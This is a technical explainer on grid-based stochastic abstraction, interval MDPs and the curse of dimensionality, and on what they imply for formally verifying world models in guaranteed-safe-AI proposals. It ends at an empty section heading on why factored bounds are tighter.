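# The curse of dimensionality in stochastic abstraction and the verification of AI world models

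## How a grid abstraction gives a safety probability, and what it costs

Stochastic abstraction is a method for proving how likely a noisy system is to stay safe. The system can be anything whose condition can be described by a list of numbers and whose next condition depends partly on chance, such as a robot, a car or a building's heating. Those numbers vary continuously, so a computer cannot check every possible condition one by one. An abstraction is a finite model of the system, built so that any result proved about the model also holds for the system. The usual approach is to divide the possible conditions into a grid and treat each box as one state of the model.

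For a system described by two or three variables, the grid method often takes no more than minutes to compute. But each added variable multiplies the number of boxes. Specialists call this the curse of dimensionality, and it is the main reason published examples rarely go far beyond a handful of variables. The problem now interests people outside control engineering because some AI safety researchers want similar proofs about advanced AI systems, whose surroundings may take a great many variables to describe.

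### The system and the question

The numbers that describe a system at a given moment are its state variables, and the dimension n is how many there are. A drone moving in a plane might need four: two for position and two for velocity. Time advances in steps. At each step the state x moves to a new state

x' = f(x, u, v)

where u is an action that a controller picks from a finite list and v is a fresh draw of random noise. The function f and the distribution of the noise together fix the transition kernel T(B | x, u), which is the probability that the next state lands in a region B when the present state is x and the controller applies u. Everything below uses the system only through this kernel.

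A common question about such a system is what its reach-avoid probability is. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2025) defines this as the probability that the system enters a goal within H steps without first hitting an obstacle or leaving a bounded region that contains the goal. Staying safe for H steps is the same problem with the goal removed. This probability depends on the policy, the rule by which the controller picks actions, so one can either check an existing policy or search for the one that maximizes the probability.

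The same method can handle more complex requirements, such as "if the robot gets wet, it must dry off before it charges". The standard technique pairs the finite model with a small automaton that tracks progress on the requirement. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) develop this technique for a very broad class of requirements in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*. The combined model contains a copy of each original state for every state of the automaton, so a more complex requirement means a larger model.

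### From cells to a bound

The method first divides the region of interest into box-shaped cells, with κ cells along each axis. Everything outside the region becomes an extra state that counts as unsafe and that the system never leaves. To keep the result valid, the method counts a cell as part of the goal only if it lies wholly inside the goal, and as unsafe if it touches an obstacle.

The next step is to assign transition probabilities between cells, which is difficult because two points in the same cell have different chances of landing in a given destination. One older approach picks a representative point in each cell, uses its probabilities for the whole cell, and adds an error term at the end. *IMPaCT* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024), which describes the authors' software tool of the same name, gives one such term, the product of the time horizon, the volume of the state space, the grid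 spacing and a constant for how fast the kernel changes from point to point. Because the horizon is a factor, the error term grows without limit as runs get longer, and the guarantee eventually becomes useless.

An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) deals with the difficulty differently. For each source cell s, action a and destination cell t, it keeps both extremes:

lower bound = the minimum of T(t | x, a) over all points x in s

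upper bound = the maximum of T(t | x, a) over all points x in s

The ambiguity set of s and a contains every probability distribution over destinations that respects these bounds. The abstraction is sound, meaning that its reported bound is never better than the truth, if for every point x in the cell the ambiguity set contains the real system's distribution at x. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) states this condition exactly. The set usually contains other distributions too, which make the reported bound more pessimistic but never wrong.

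Finding the extremes can itself be hard. If the noise is independent and normal along each axis, the chance of landing in a box is a product of one factor per axis, and a popular shortcut minimises each factor separately and multiplies the results. The separate minima may occur at different points of the cell, so their product can be lower than the true probability at any single point. The resulting bound is still sound, but the shortcut adds to the method's conservatism, the gap between the bound it reports and the true value. When f and the noise are both unknown, Nazeri and colleagues show how to estimate the bounds from recorded transitions, given a known limit on how sharply f can vary. The guarantee then holds with a chosen statistical confidence rather than with certainty.

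Robust value iteration turns the intervals into a probability. It works backwards from the end of the time horizon. Write Vₖ(s) for the guaranteed probability of success from cell s with k steps left. With no steps left, V₀ is 1 in the goal cells and 0 everywhere else. Goal cells keep the value 1 and unsafe cells keep the value 0. For every other cell,

Vₖ(s) = max over actions a, of the min over distributions γ in the ambiguity set, of Σₜ γ(t) Vₖ₋₁(t)

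The sum is the average value of the next state. The inner minimum uses the least favourable distribution that the bounds permit, and the outer maximum selects the action whose worst-case value is highest. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game against an adversary called "nature". Real noise is not adversarial, but assuming that it is ensures that the answer holds whichever distribution in the set is the true one.

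The inner minimum is an optimisation problem with one unknown for each cell, and a sorting routine solves it. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) gives the algorithm in a dozen lines of code. It first assigns every destination its lower bound. These bounds add up to less than 1, so it then distributes the remaining probability in order from the worst value to the best, filling each destination to its upper bound before moving on, until none is left.

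To control the real system, the controller looks up which cell the current state lies in and applies the action that the calculation chose for that cell. Running the recursion again with the most favourable distribution instead of the least favourable gives an upper bound. For any sound abstraction of this family whose cells line up with the goal and the obstacles, the real system's success probability under this controller lies between the lower and upper bounds, and so does the best success probability that any controller could achieve (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026, *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*).

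### One variable, four cells

A small case shows all of this in numbers. Take a system with a single variable and no controller,

x' = 0.8x + w

where w follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Each step pulls the state a fifth of the way back towards zero and then adds a random kick. The safe set is [-1, 1], and the question is how likely the state is to remain there. With no actions to choose from, the IMDP reduces to an interval Markov chain, as the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes, and the max over actions drops out.

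If we divide the safe set into four cells of width 0.5, one of them is [0, 0.5]. From a point x, the next state follows a bell curve centred on 0.8x, so for points in this cell the centre lies between 0 and 0.4. At x = 0, the centre is on the left edge of the cell, so half of the curve lies outside the cell and the chance of staying is 0.50. At x = 0.3125, the centre is 0.25, the middle of the cell, and the chance of staying is 0.99. These are the lowest and highest chances for any point in the cell, so the interval for staying runs from about 0.50 to about 0.99. The interval is wide because the finite model records only which cell the state is in.

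The outer cell [0.5, 1] is where the danger lies. Its points send the centre of the curve to somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8, and the bounds are these:

| Destination from [0.5, 1] | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the safe set | 0.000 | 0.023 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.159 | 0.988 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.001 | 0.841 |
| The two cells below zero | 0.000 | 0.000 |

V₀ is 1 in all four cells and 0 outside them, because we are computing the probability of staying safe. The first step of value iteration therefore depends only on the chance of leaving. From [0.5, 1] that chance is at most 0.023, so V₁ = 0.977. From [0, 0.5] it is at most about one in a billion, so V₁ is practically 1. The two cells below zero have the same values by symmetry.

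The second step uses the sorting routine. From [0.5, 1], the lower bounds account for 0.160 of the probability, which leaves 0.840 to assign. The routine starts with the worst destination, which is outside, with value 0, and assigns it the maximum of 0.023. The next worst is [0.5, 1] itself, with value 0.977. It has room for 0.829 more, so it gets all of the remaining 0.817 and ends with 0.976. The inner cell keeps its minimum of 0.001. The average value is then 0.976 × 0.977 + 0.001 × 1, or about 0.955. A state that starts anywhere in [0.5, 1] therefore has at least a 95.5% chance of surviving two steps.

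The bound is lower than the true two-step survival probability, which is about 0.976 from the most dangerous starting point, x = 1. A state that starts at 1 and survives the first step has usually drifted in towards 0.8, where it is safer. But the finite model records only that the state is still in [0.5, 1], so the calculation has to allow for it being back at 1.

For states that start in the inner cell, the same effect is far larger in relative terms. The bound on the chance of leaving the safe set within two steps is 0.36%, while the real chance, even from the edge at 0.5, is about 6 in 100 million. A state that crosses just past 0.5 on the first step is in almost no danger, but the calculation must treat it as if it might have landed at 1.

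Narrower cells fix this because they specify the state's position more precisely. The table shows the upper bound on the chance of leaving within two steps as the grid gets finer.

| Number of cells | Starting at x = 1 | Starting at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.0036 |
| 8 | 0.038 | 0.00001 |
| 16 | 0.028 | 0.0000008 |
| True value | 0.024 | 0.00000006 |

For some IMDPs, the gap between the bounds stays wide however small the cells are. The example uses the exact extremes of the kernel, and Gracia and Lahijanian note that with bounds this tight the gap vanishes as the cells shrink. For general nonlinear systems, however, many tools work from reachable sets. They divide the noise as well as the state space into pieces, and for each piece of noise they compute the set of states that a whole cell could move to. The lower bound counts only the pieces whose set fits entirely inside the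 destination cell, while the upper bound counts every piece whose set touches it. If the dynamics stretch distances, each set is wider than a cell at every resolution, so it always crosses cell boundaries. Gracia and Lahijanian construct a system for which such an IMDP returns a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 at every resolution. On a one-variable temperature-control benchmark, they found that eight rounds of refinement did not narrow the IMDP's gap, while an abstraction that assigns probability to clusters of cells closed it to within 2%.

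### What the grid costs

With one variable, doubling the number of cells is cheap. With n variables and κ cells along each axis, the grid has κⁿ cells, and the IMDP needs a lower and an upper bound for every combination of source cell, action and destination cell. Writing |A| for the number of actions, that comes to

2 × κⁿ × κⁿ × |A| = 2κ^(2n)|A|

numbers, the formula that Nazeri and colleagues give for a flat model, one that stores a bound for every pair of joint states. Take a fairly coarse grid of eight cells per axis, a single action, and 8 bytes for each number.

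| State variables | Cells | Memory for the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 65.5 kB |
| 3 | 512 | 4.2 MB |
| 4 | 4,096 | 268 MB |
| 5 | 32,768 | 17 GB |
| 6 | 262,144 | 1.1 TB |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | 70.4 TB |

Each extra variable multiplies the memory required by 64. The last two rows correspond to real benchmarks. Mathiesen and colleagues tried to run a six-variable and a seven-variable linear system through IMPaCT on a machine with 200 GB of memory, but both runs ran out of memory. They later calculated the figures of 1.1 TB and 70.4 TB from the formula.

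The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in the 1950s, in his work on dynamic programming, which solves a problem over time by working backwards from the end. Robust value iteration developed from dynamic programming and suffers from the same curse.

Computing time also grows with the square of the number of cells, because each step of value iteration sorts the destinations for every cell and every action. A system with few variables can still need a lot of memory if it has many actions. In the same set of experiments, a two-variable robot model with 1,600 cells and 441 possible actions took up about 16 GB in IMPaCT.

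The formula overstates the memory needed because it assumes that the computer stores every entry. The probability of moving from one cell to another in one step is negligible for most pairs of cells, and a tool can leave those entries out, which makes room for a variable or two more. For one benchmark, a neural-network model of a cart balancing a pole with four variables, two actions and 192,000 cells, a full table would need about 1.2 TB. An existing IMDP method used only 1.6 GB, but it took almost twelve hours to build the abstraction, and its average lower bound rounded to zero. On the six-variable system, that method ran out of memory too.

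Parallel computing helps in the same limited way. Wooding and Lavaei built IMPaCT to spread the work over many processors, which divides the time by roughly the number of threads. At eight cells per axis, a 64-fold speed-up allows only one more variable in the same time. Their benchmarks include a system with 14 variables. By the formula, 14 variables need 4.3 GB with two cells per axis and one action, but 366 TB with three cells per axis. High dimensions are feasible if the grid is coarse enough, but a coarse grid is what made the bounds poor in the one-variable example.

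The two demands compete for the same memory, and the effect appears well below 14 variables. Mathiesen and colleagues report on a four-variable model of a building's heating, divided into 1,225 cells, or about six per axis. IMPaCT's average lower bound on the probability of staying safe was 0.17, and the average gap between its lower and upper bounds was 0.82. These bounds were valid but gave almost no information about the true probability. Doubling the number of cells along every axis would tighten them but require 256 times the memory. Factored models, which store bounds for each variable separately, avoid some of this memory use for systems whose noise has the right structure.

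### Why the cost matters for guaranteed safe AI

Heating systems and planar robots can live with a limit of a few variables. A more ambitious proposal may not be able to. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, since testers may simply fail to find the serious failures. They want developers to supply a quantified guarantee instead, and they define a guaranteed safe AI system by three components:

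- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world around it;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that the AI never violates the specification, or a sound upper bound on the probability that it does. A grid abstraction gives the second kind. The kernel serves as the world model, the reach-avoid requirement is the specification, and robust value iteration is the verifier.

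The safety guarantee is relative to the world model, so it depends on how accurate the model is. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover all future effects that bear on the specification, and that it err on the side of caution where it can. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of a thousand steps, that lower bound is only about 37%. Accuracy therefore matters a great deal, and it tends to require more variables.

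World models come in two broad kinds, learned and explicit. In a learned model, a neural network called an encoder compresses observations, such as camera images, into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts how that list will change after each action. The space of such lists is the latent space. Each list commonly has hundreds of numbers or more, and nobody chose what the individual numbers mean. Engineers, and increasingly language models, write explicit models as equations, causal models or programs in which each variable stands for something a person can name and check. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. They place trained black-box simulators near the bottom and causal models that human experts have fully audited well above them.

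For the grid method, the number of variables in a model matters more than the kind of model. Suppose a learned model has a small latent space of 32 numbers, and the grid divides each axis into only two intervals. The grid then has 4.3 billion cells, and the table of bounds for a single action takes up about 295 million terabytes.

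## The case that rich world models are out of reach

Numbers like these lead some people to conclude that proofs about rich world models will never be practical. Their case is clearest as an argument with four premises:

1. A proof that bounds the probability of failure has to cover the whole state space at some resolution.
2. The cost of covering it grows exponentially with the number of variables.
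3. A world model fit for a general-purpose AI has hundreds of variables or more.
4. Such a model has no structure that would bring the cost down.

If all four are true, no computer anyone could build would finish the proof. Even with two intervals per axis, 300 variables give more cells than there are atoms in the observable universe.

People with more hopeful views each reject one of these premises. Those who work on factored models think that world models have helpful structure, because most variables directly influence only a few others. Those who want to verify components separately also think there is helpful structure, but look for it in how a system divides into parts. Those who want to compress the model before verifying it doubt that a safety question involves hundreds of variables. Those who prefer certificates or sampling deny that a proof has to work through the state space cell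 by cell. Hardly anyone disputes that the computation a grid requires grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the evidence for that premise is the strongest.

### The price of halving the error

Written out in full, the error term that Wooding and Lavaei give for the older grid method, with one representative point per cell, is

|P(real system succeeds) − P(finite model succeeds)| ≤ ρ = K × H × L × η

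In this formula, K is the number of time steps. H is the Lipschitz constant of the transition kernel, which limits how fast the probability density of the next state can change as the current state changes. L is the volume of the region the grid covers, and η is the largest distance between any point and the representative of its cell, so it shrinks in proportion to the cell width.

The formula comes from following the error through one step. Replacing a state by its representative moves it by at most η, which changes the density of the next state by at most Hη at any point. Adding up that change over the region gives at most HLη. The same error can occur at each of the K steps, which gives the factor K.

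The one-variable system from the previous section, x' = 0.8x + w on [-1, 1], has H of about 19 and L = 2. The formula requires about 7,700 cells to guarantee an error below 0.01 over two steps. With 16 cells, the interval method came within 0.004 of the true value at the most dangerous starting point, so the formula greatly overstates what a good method needs. The formula gets worse as variables are added. For two independent copies of the system side by side, H is about four times as large and L doubles, so the cells must be more than eight times narrower for the same guarantee, and the grid needs about 7.6 billion of them.

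The formula is more useful for showing how the number of cells needed for a given accuracy grows with dimension. With everything else fixed, halving the error means halving η, which doubles the number of cells along every axis and multiplies the total by 2ⁿ. That is 128 times as many cells with seven variables and about 10³⁰ times as many with a hundred.

An IMDP has no separate error term of this kind, but tightening its bounds usually also requires narrower cells. Each halving of the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ and the size of the flat table by 4ⁿ.

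### Could a cleverer algorithm avoid it?

All of this concerns particular methods. *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1989) proves a theorem that comes close to showing that every possible method has the same problem. It considers a controller that tries to minimise its total cost over an unlimited future, with later costs discounted. The state is a point in an n-dimensional unit cube, and the control is a point in an m-dimensional one. The algorithm cannot see the formula for the system. It can only choose a current state, a control and a next state, and receive the cost and the transition density at that point. It must then report the lowest achievable cost from every starting state to within ε.

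They proved that for small ε any such algorithm needs, on the hardest problems of this class, a number of queries that grows at least as fast as

(1/ε)^(2n + m)

or (1/ε)^(2n) if there are no controls. The 2n appears because the transition density depends on two states, the current one and the next. It is the same 2n as in the memory formula for a flat model. With six variables and no controls, halving the error multiplies the number of queries by 4,096.

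The proof also shows why an algorithm of this kind has to cover the space. It starts with a simple system in which the next state is equally likely to be anywhere and the cost is the first coordinate of the current state. It then divides the set of all possible queries into small cubes of side δ. If the algorithm makes fewer queries than a quarter of the number of cubes, many cubes contain no query, and the system could behave differently there without the algorithm detecting it.

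Chow and Tsitsiklis use this freedom to build a second system. In some of the unvisited cubes, they slightly raise the probability of moving to low-cost states, and in others they lower the probability of moving to high-cost states by the same amount. Every query the algorithm made would get the same answer in both systems, so the algorithm must report the same costs for both. But the true optimal costs differ by an amount proportional to δ, so the reported costs must be wrong by at least half that difference for one of the systems. The algorithm can rule out the second system only by querying more cubes, even if it chooses each query in light of the earlier answers.

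The result is also tight, because known grid methods match it to within a constant factor. A better way of choosing where to query would therefore help little on this class of problems.

The theorem has limited implications for world models. It assumes only that the costs and the transition density satisfy a Lipschitz condition, and Chow and Tsitsiklis expected a lower exponent for smoother problems. The constant factor in the bound depends on n and m, so the theorem describes how fast the required computation grows as the error shrinks, not how much computation any particular proof needs. The theorem's proof also covers only calculating the optimal cost, not finding a good policy. Chow and Tsitsiklis originally claimed that the same bound held for finding a near-optimal policy, but in *Errata "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"* (2007) they accepted that their short argument for this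 was insufficient, although they still thought the claim was probably true.

The theorem's most important limit is that it is about the worst case in a class. It shows that no single algorithm can handle every Lipschitz system efficiently, but a particular system may still be easy, and a verifier usually has the system's equations and can use them.

The 14-variable benchmark in IMPaCT is a good example. The table of results lists 16,384 cells, which is 2¹⁴, or two per axis. The equations are

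xᵢ' = 0.8xᵢ + 0.2 × noise, for i = 1 to 14

so each variable evolves entirely on its own. The chance that all 14 stay between -0.5 and 0.5 is therefore the chance for one variable, multiplied by itself 14 times. Anyone who notices this can solve a one-variable problem on a grid of a thousand cells and take the 14th power of the answer. A grid on the joint space misses it completely. If the noise is standard normal, a state in the middle of the region has an 84% chance of surviving one step. A grid that cuts each axis in two at zero can guarantee only 0.6%, because it must allow for the state being in the far corner of its cell.

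### Randomness as a way out

Another possible escape is to accept an answer that is accurate with high probability instead of with certainty. Economists also solve dynamic programs with many variables, and *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (Rust, 1997) showed that randomized algorithms can avoid the exponential cost for a class of problems with finitely many actions. These algorithms draw a random sample of states, solve the problem on the sample alone, and use the solution to estimate the value everywhere else. The sample only has to grow polynomially with the number of variables, for example as its square or cube.

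Rust's result weakens the pessimist's case less than it first appears to, because it covers only a narrow class of problems. *A Comment on "Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality"* (Bray, 2022) proved that Rust's approach works only if the problem is close to one in which almost all of the variables behave like fresh random draws. Of d variables, only around log(d) can depend meaningfully on past states and actions, which is about seven when d is a thousand.

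The method requires a limit on the transition density. Rust assumed a fixed limit, and Bray allows it to grow as a polynomial in the number of variables. If every variable stays close to its previous value, give or take 0.1, the density for one variable peaks at about 4. For d independent variables the peak is about 4ᵈ, which soon exceeds any polynomial as d grows. Nearly all of the probability then sits in a tiny part of the space, and a random sample of states will almost certainly miss it. Most physical systems are like this, since objects tend to be near where they were a moment ago.

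Bray's result applies to one algorithm and does not rule out others. For example, one can estimate a single policy's success rate by running it many times, without knowing the value of every state. But Rust's method for finding the value of every state avoids the curse of dimensionality only given a kind of structure that few interesting world models will have.

### What better engineering buys

A bigger computer does little to offset exponential growth. At eight cells per axis, each added variable multiplies the size of the flat table by 64, so a thousandfold increase in memory makes room for log(1,000)/log(64), or about 1.7, more variables. A millionfold increase makes room for about 3.3.

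Parallel computing has the same weakness. Wooding and Lavaei ran the main benchmarks of their tool, IMPaCT, on a machine with two 64-core processors and 2 TB of memory. IMPaCT built the abstraction of the 14-variable system in 28 minutes, while StocHy, an older tool, had not finished after 24 hours. The speedup is impressive, but the grid had only two cells per axis. A seven-variable model of a building was harder, with 107,163 cells, which works out to 21 along each of two axes and only three along each of the other five. IMPaCT took about three and a half hours to compute the bounds on the transition probabilities, and then more than 24 hours for the safety calculation.

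Better algorithms also help. For the 14-variable system, replacing a general-purpose optimiser with the sorting routine cut the calculation from 623 seconds to 68. At eight cells per axis, a ninefold speed-up is enough to add about half a variable without increasing the computing time.

AMYTISS, another tool, can save more memory by not storing the table at all. Instead, it computes each transition probability when needed and then discards it. Only the value of each cell has to stay in memory, so memory use grows as κⁿ instead of κ²ⁿ, and twice as many variables fit. However, this doesn't reduce the number of probabilities to compute. With ten variables and eight cells per axis, the values take up less than 9 GB, but each step of value iteration involves about 10¹⁸ transition probabilities. At a billion per second, a single step would take 36 years.

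Adaptive grids use small cells only where large ones would make the bound too loose. In the one-variable example, small cells are useful near the edge of the safe set, where the danger is. But in high dimensions, almost everything is near an edge. In a grid with eight cells per axis, 44% of the cells touch the boundary when there are two variables, 87% when there are seven, and 98% when there are 14. An adaptive grid can still use far fewer cells if the danger depends on only a few of the variables, but then the saving comes from the structure of the problem, which the pessimist assumes is missing.

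Researchers can also get more precision from the same cells by tightening the ambiguity set. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) illustrates a weakness of ordinary intervals with a two-variable example in which the noise falls into five equally likely ranges. For one of these ranges, the next state could land in either of two neighbouring cells but nowhere else, so the probability of landing in the pair is at least one fifth. An IMDP bounds each cell separately, and the lower bound for each of these two is zero. Its ambiguity set therefore includes a distribution that gives the pair no probability, which the real system can never do.

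Their multi-interval MDP fixes this by adding bounds for clusters of cells. A set-valued MDP goes further. It assigns each range of noise its exact probability and lets the adversary choose only where in the corresponding cluster the state lands. The inner minimum then becomes

Σ over noise ranges c of P(c) × (the lowest value of any cell in the cluster for c)

which a computer can find by a simple search. For the same division of the state space and the noise, Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the set-valued version is never looser than the IMDP or the multi-interval version, however one picks the clusters for the latter.

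But the set-valued model still needs an entry for every cell, so its memory is proportional to κⁿ times the number of actions, the number of noise ranges and the size of the largest cluster. As the dimension rises, the clusters overlap more, and Gracia and Lahijanian find that the amount of computation grows relative to an IMDP's.

Unlike a bigger computer, tighter sets may let a coarser grid do the same job. A 1.1 TB flat table can cover six variables at eight cells per axis, nine at four, or 18 at two. Going from eight cells to four therefore makes room for more additional variables than a thousandfold increase in memory would. But each axis needs at least two cells, because a single cell gives no information about that variable. Even if some future method gave excellent bounds from two cells per axis, a flat table for 100 variables would be far too big to store.

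Current tools illustrate these limits. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 results of a friendly competition between verification tools. On a two-variable robot model, IntervalMDP.jl achieved an average gap of just 0.02 percentage points between its lower and upper bounds. On a three-variable model of a patient under anaesthesia, the average gap was 66 points. A seven-variable building model had 4.9 million cells, which the tool fitted into 781 MB by storing bounds for each variable separately, but the guaranteed probability of staying safe was below one in ten billion in every cell. A seven-variable vehicle model took about 30 hours and yielded a guarantee of zero, because no cell fitted entirely inside the target. The competition also has a benchmark with 50 variables, but the tools that attempted it in 2025 used versions with two or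 three. The most encouraging result came from SySCoRe, which reduced the seven-variable building model to two variables before applying a grid. In 71 seconds, it found a controller with a guaranteed success probability of up to 97%.

Memory was no longer the obstacle when IntervalMDP.jl analysed the seven-variable building, but the resulting bound was useless, so fitting a large model into a computer isn't enough. SySCoRe got a useful answer for a building with just as many variables, so the number of variables alone did not make the problem hopeless.

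### How large is a rich world model?

Learned world models are far larger than anything in that competition. One historical example is DreamerV3, an agent that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft by practising inside its own world model. In its original configuration, part of its latent state consists of 32 variables, each with 32 possible values. These variables are already discrete, so a verifier would avoid the error that comes from cutting continuous variables into cells. But they still allow 32³² = 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. The model also has a memory of hundreds or thousands of continuous numbers.

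Newer models can be much larger. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 and has used to plan robot arm movements, divides each video frame into a 16-by-16 grid of patches and represents each patch with 1,408 numbers. That makes 360,448 numbers per frame. If a verifier split the range of each number into two intervals, the number of cells would have more than 100,000 digits.

These figures overstate the true dimension of the problem, because nothing forces an encoder to use as few numbers as possible, and many of its numbers carry overlapping information. If the camera shows a robot arm with seven joints and a single cup on a table, seven angles describe the arm's position and six more numbers describe the cup's position and orientation. Thirteen numbers can therefore describe a scene for which V-JEPA 2 uses 360,448. The combinations that occur are a tiny part of the latent space, but a verifier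 would still have to prove that the system never leaves that part.

This weakens the claim that a world model needs hundreds of variables, at least for a narrow task. But the pessimistic case holds with far fewer. At eight cells per axis, a flat table for 13 variables takes up about five trillion terabytes, and those variables don't include the speeds of the arm and the cup. Reducing a model from hundreds of thousands of numbers to a dozen would be a remarkable achievement, but the result would still be too large for a flat grid.

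For more ambitious safety questions, even a small explicit model may be hard to find. Some advocates of formal proofs have suggested machines that synthesise DNA only after proving that it is safe. Taken literally, this would require a model of how an unfamiliar sequence affects the human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois published a simulation of 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell containing two billion atoms. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Proponents reply that a useful proof could address a much narrower question, such as whether the machine can make any of a list of known pathogens.

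The number of variables depends heavily on what one is trying to prove. Proving that a warehouse robot won't hit anyone might take a few dozen. For a general assistant whose advice could affect almost anything, the number has no obvious upper limit, so the premise looks right for that kind of AI.

### Objections that sound similar

Critics of formal verification often object to the size of the AI model itself, rather than the number of state variables. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that model weights are intractable to reason about because even a small model has a few billion parameters, which he considers far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers is not a valid simplification, because the conclusions would be irrelevant to the program that actually runs. Hatfield-Dodds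 maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library, and says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers overclaim.

His objection is about the AI, while the four-premise argument is about the world in which it acts. In a grid abstraction, the AI is the policy, and the verifier needs to know which actions that policy might choose from anywhere in a given cell. A bigger network makes this harder to determine for each cell but does not change the number of cells. The grid method fails for even a tiny controller in a world with 100 variables, but it can handle a huge network that controls a two-variable system, provided that someone can bound the network's outputs. If the AI produces a short plan or a small program, a verifier can check that output without analyzing the weights.

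Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is that a world model may not match reality. He thinks combining a world model, a specification and a verifier moves the safety problem rather than solving it, because someone then has to show that the model is accurate enough. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. On DNA synthesis, he points out that biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so nobody could write the model down even with unlimited computing power.

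This is a serious objection, but it supports a different conclusion. If the model is wrong, we may learn little about the world from a proof, even one that is easy to compute. A proof about an accurate model could be very useful, but it may require too much computation. Faster verification would not make the model more accurate, and improving accuracy tends to require more variables, which makes verification harder.

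Measurement poses a similar problem. Even a perfect model needs the system's starting state as input, and measuring that state is a huge task for some systems. In 2024, scientists at Google published a detailed map of about one millionth of a human brain, and the data came to 1.4 petabytes. A verifier can allow for an unknown starting state by taking the worst case over all the possibilities, but if there are too many, the bound will be useless.

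### The weakest premise

One of the four premises, that a flat grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, is well established. The premise that a model needs many variables is plausible for general-purpose AI but doubtful for narrower tasks. The premise that the whole space must be covered holds for any method that learns about a system only by querying it point by point, but a verifier with access to the equations can reason about whole regions at once.

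The claim that world models have no helpful structure has the least support. Chow and Tsitsiklis's lower bound does not establish it, because the hard systems in their proof are artificial, with small changes hidden wherever the algorithm didn't check. Real systems are rarely like that. The temperature in one room of a building depends mostly on the rooms next to it, and a car's fuel level has no direct effect on where a pedestrian steps. A pessimist can fairly answer that a few weak links between variables may be enough to defeat a method that relies on such structure, and that nobody has yet verified a rich world model this way. That is a good reason for doubt, but far from a proof that it can't be done.

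## The case for factored models

Researchers who build factored models argue that world models do have some helpful structure. A flat model of a drone stores the probability of each change in altitude separately for every change in battery level that might accompany it. If the random influences on altitude and battery are independent, most of these entries are redundant. A factored model stores one set of bounds for altitude and another for the battery, and multiplies them to bound a joint probability.

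### What independent noise allows

Suppose that each variable has its own source of noise,

xᵢ' = fᵢ(x, u, vᵢ), for i = 1 to n

and that v₁ to vₙ are independent of each other. The function fᵢ may use the whole current state x, so the variables can still influence each other from one step to the next. The assumption is only that, once we know the current state and action, learning where one variable lands tells us nothing about where the others land. For a box B with sides B₁ to Bₙ, the transition kernel is then a product,

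T(B | x, u) = T₁(B₁ | x, u) × … × Tₙ(Bₙ | x, u)

where Tᵢ is the chance that variable i lands in Bᵢ.

For each source cell and action, the model now needs a lower and an upper bound for κ intervals on each of n axes. That makes 2nκ numbers, where a flat model needs 2κⁿ. There are still κⁿ source cells, so the total is

2nκ × κⁿ × |A| = 2nκ^(n+1)|A|

instead of 2κ^(2n)|A|. Mathiesen and colleagues call a model of this kind an orthogonally decoupled IMDP, and Nazeri and colleagues call it a factored IMDP. With eight cells per axis, one action and 8 bytes per number, the savings are large:

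| State variables | Joint cells | Memory for a factored model | Reduction from a flat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,096 | 2.1 MB | 128 times |
| 7 | 2.1 million | 1.9 GB | 37,000 times |
| 10 | 1.1 billion | 1.4 TB | 13 million times |
| 13 | 550 billion | 915 TB | 5.3 billion times |

Each extra variable multiplies the memory a factored model needs by a little more than eight, compared with 64 for a flat model. The same amount of memory can therefore hold a model with nearly twice as many variables. A factored model with thirteen variables, enough to describe the positions of a robot arm and a cup, would fit in the memory of a large data centre.

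### When the noise is shared

A factored model needs the independence assumption to be accurate. Suppose a gust pushes two drones both left or both right with equal probability. Each drone then has a 50% chance of going left. A factored model built from those correct figures gives each of the four combinations a 25% chance, although two of them never happen. If the mission fails whenever the drones move in the same direction, the model gives a 50% chance of success when the true chance is zero.

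Wider intervals do not fix this. The variables are independent in every distribution in a product ambiguity set, so the set can never contain the true distribution, in which they are dependent. Nazeri and colleagues prove in general that if the kernel does not split into a product at the resolution of the grid, no product set can be a sound abstraction of it, however loose the bounds on each variable.

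One partial remedy is to change coordinates, which sometimes restores independence. If we describe the drones by their average position and the distance between them, the gust affects only the average. But an obstacle with straight sides in the old coordinates may cut diagonally across the new cells.

Mathiesen and colleagues also handle noise that is a mixture of normal distributions, each with independent axes. They build a factored model for each component and bound the weights used to combine them. In principle such mixtures can approximate any distribution, but each component adds another full set of bounds. In a two-variable test with two components, the average lower bound was 0.411, compared with 0.366 for a flat model.

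### Why the bounds are also tighter

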